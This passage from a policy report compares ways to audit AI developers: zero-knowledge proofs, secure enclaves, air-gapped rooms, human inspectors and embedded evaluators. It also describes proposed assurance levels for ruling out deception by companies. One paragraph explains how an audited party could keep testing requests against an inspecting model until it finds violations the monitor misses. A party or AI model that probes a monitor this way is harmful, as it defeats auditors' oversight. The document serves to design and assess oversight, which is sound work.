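Most proof systems, including FlashProve, hide the weights but not the architecture, because the number of layers and their sizes determine the structure of the proof. A developer whose advantage lies in an unusual architecture would therefore reveal it with the first proof. Cankaya mentions one method that hides the architecture and reveals only the model's approximate scale, but it works on image-recognition networks, not language models.

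Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that the time a proof takes could reveal something about the weights. Batches and fixed release times would help with this, as they would in the evaluation room. Song argues that if an honest operator sometimes can't produce a proof because the two versions of the model disagree, the pattern of failures also gradually reveals information about the hidden calculations.

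These systems also don't yet suit a rival state's audit. Anyone checking a FlashProve proof needs the prompt and the reply, which a customer already has but the auditor in Cankaya's design must not see. The proof would have to hide the text while showing that the text matches the tap's hashes. Proving the hashes seems practical, since Solberg measured about 2.8 microseconds for each step of a common hash function, or roughly a millisecond for a 24-kilobyte request. But someone still has to build and test the combined system.

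#### Correct arithmetic isn't good judgement

A mathematical proof can show that an approved model produced a reply, but it can't rule out that the reply helped with a fraud, because nobody can define fraud mathematically.

The audited party could prove that an agreed inspecting model read the contract request and output "no violation", but this wouldn't prove that the output was correct. The audited party would also have to run the inspecting model itself, so it could test requests until it found violating ones that the model failed to flag. In the air-gapped room, the auditor could load a screening program on its own cluster, though the audited party would still have to approve the program.

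A proof is only as reliable as the software that checks it. FlashProve's designers used Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, to prove that their protocol is sound. Help Net Security notes that the paper, the Lean version and the fast program people would run might not match exactly. Still, the checking software is much smaller and easier to inspect than a modern AI chip, and each state could write its own.

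### Sending a person instead

A human inspector avoids most of these technical problems. The auditor could send staff with security clearances to read documents, question engineers and run tests on the developer's premises, under supervision and without taking anything away.

People can follow up on something odd. The outside researchers who spent six days at OpenAI could report on the agents' message board, but an auditor limited to yes-or-no questions would have had to think to ask whether one existed.

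But nobody can wipe an inspector's memory after an inspection. An inspector with a good memory or a scrap of paper could easily take away the ten secret training settings in the earlier example. A company can sue an inspector who passes them to a rival, but a state has no such remedy once another state's inspector has gone home.

Brundage and colleagues suggest limiting the damage by showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. They also suggest that AI could summarise material too sensitive to share directly. To keep auditors independent, they want them to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between audit work and the industry. The wait should also make what an inspector remembers less valuable to the next employer.

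Supervision is also a problem for the auditor, because an escort who sees which files the inspector opens can work out what the inspector suspects. An inspector might understand one suspicious project very well but would be too slow to compare thousands of replies with the model that supposedly wrote them.

#### Evaluators who stay

An *embedded evaluator* works inside the company for a long period instead of visiting before a release. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded outside evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Both companies have since agreed under the White House accord to hire an external auditor, which is a step toward embedded evaluation but doesn't by itself put anyone inside the company day to day.

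An evaluator posted at an AI company could catch a great deal if allowed to see training runs as they happen, talk to staff alone and publish without the company's permission. If the evaluator sees only what a manager selects, the arrangement would mostly lend the company credibility.

#### How much assurance does an inspection give?

Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) to make this difference visible:

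- **AAL-1** corresponds to the best current practice. They recommend it as a starting point for all developers of leading models.
- **AAL-2** gives auditors more non-public information, relies less on the company's word and looks at the whole company instead of one model. They want the most advanced developers to reach it soon.
- **AAL-3** takes still fewer of the company's claims for granted. It isn't yet feasible, technically or organisationally.
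- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out any deception serious enough to matter. It isn't feasible yet either.

An inspector taking notes can probably support the lower two levels. Ruling out deception takes evidence that doesn't depend on what the company chooses to show, such as hashes recorded before anyone knew which the auditor would pick, so Brundage and colleagues call for research and early trials to make the upper levels possible. Inspectors and isolated environments are therefore partly complementary.

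For a company and an auditor in the same country, the most sensible combination now seems to be an embedded evaluator with an enclave for the secret tests. Proofs could then show that customers get the model the evaluator tested. Rival states can rely much less on people or on a shared chip maker, so the air-gapped room remains their best option for judging how a model was used. If proofs can eventually handle ordinary AI arithmetic and hide the text, they could replace it for the simpler task of showing which model ran.

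| | Air-gapped room | Secure enclave | Zero-knowledge proof | Human inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be trusted | Each side's own machines, the guards and simple optical parts | Chip makers and whoever can touch the machine | The cryptography and one's own checking software | The inspector, and the company's account of what it shows |
| What can be checked | Which model ran, secret tests and, less reliably, banned uses | Secret tests and, with limits, a model's internals | Which model produced a reply, but not with secret questions | Almost anything, including the unexpected, in small amounts |
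| What can leak | The agreed result, stray signals and deliberate faults | Everything inside, if someone breaks the chip | Usually the architecture, and perhaps clues from timing and failures | Whatever the inspector remembers, and what the auditor suspects |
| Cost | Perhaps three racks per site, plus guards and inspections | From a few percent to several times the normal running time | About 72 times the normal GPU time for each request proved | Skilled people's time, which is hard to scale up |
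| Readiness | Some parts work, but nobody has built the whole room | One trial with real secrets on both sides, on a small commercial model | Research prototypes on public models | In use now at the lower assurance levels |
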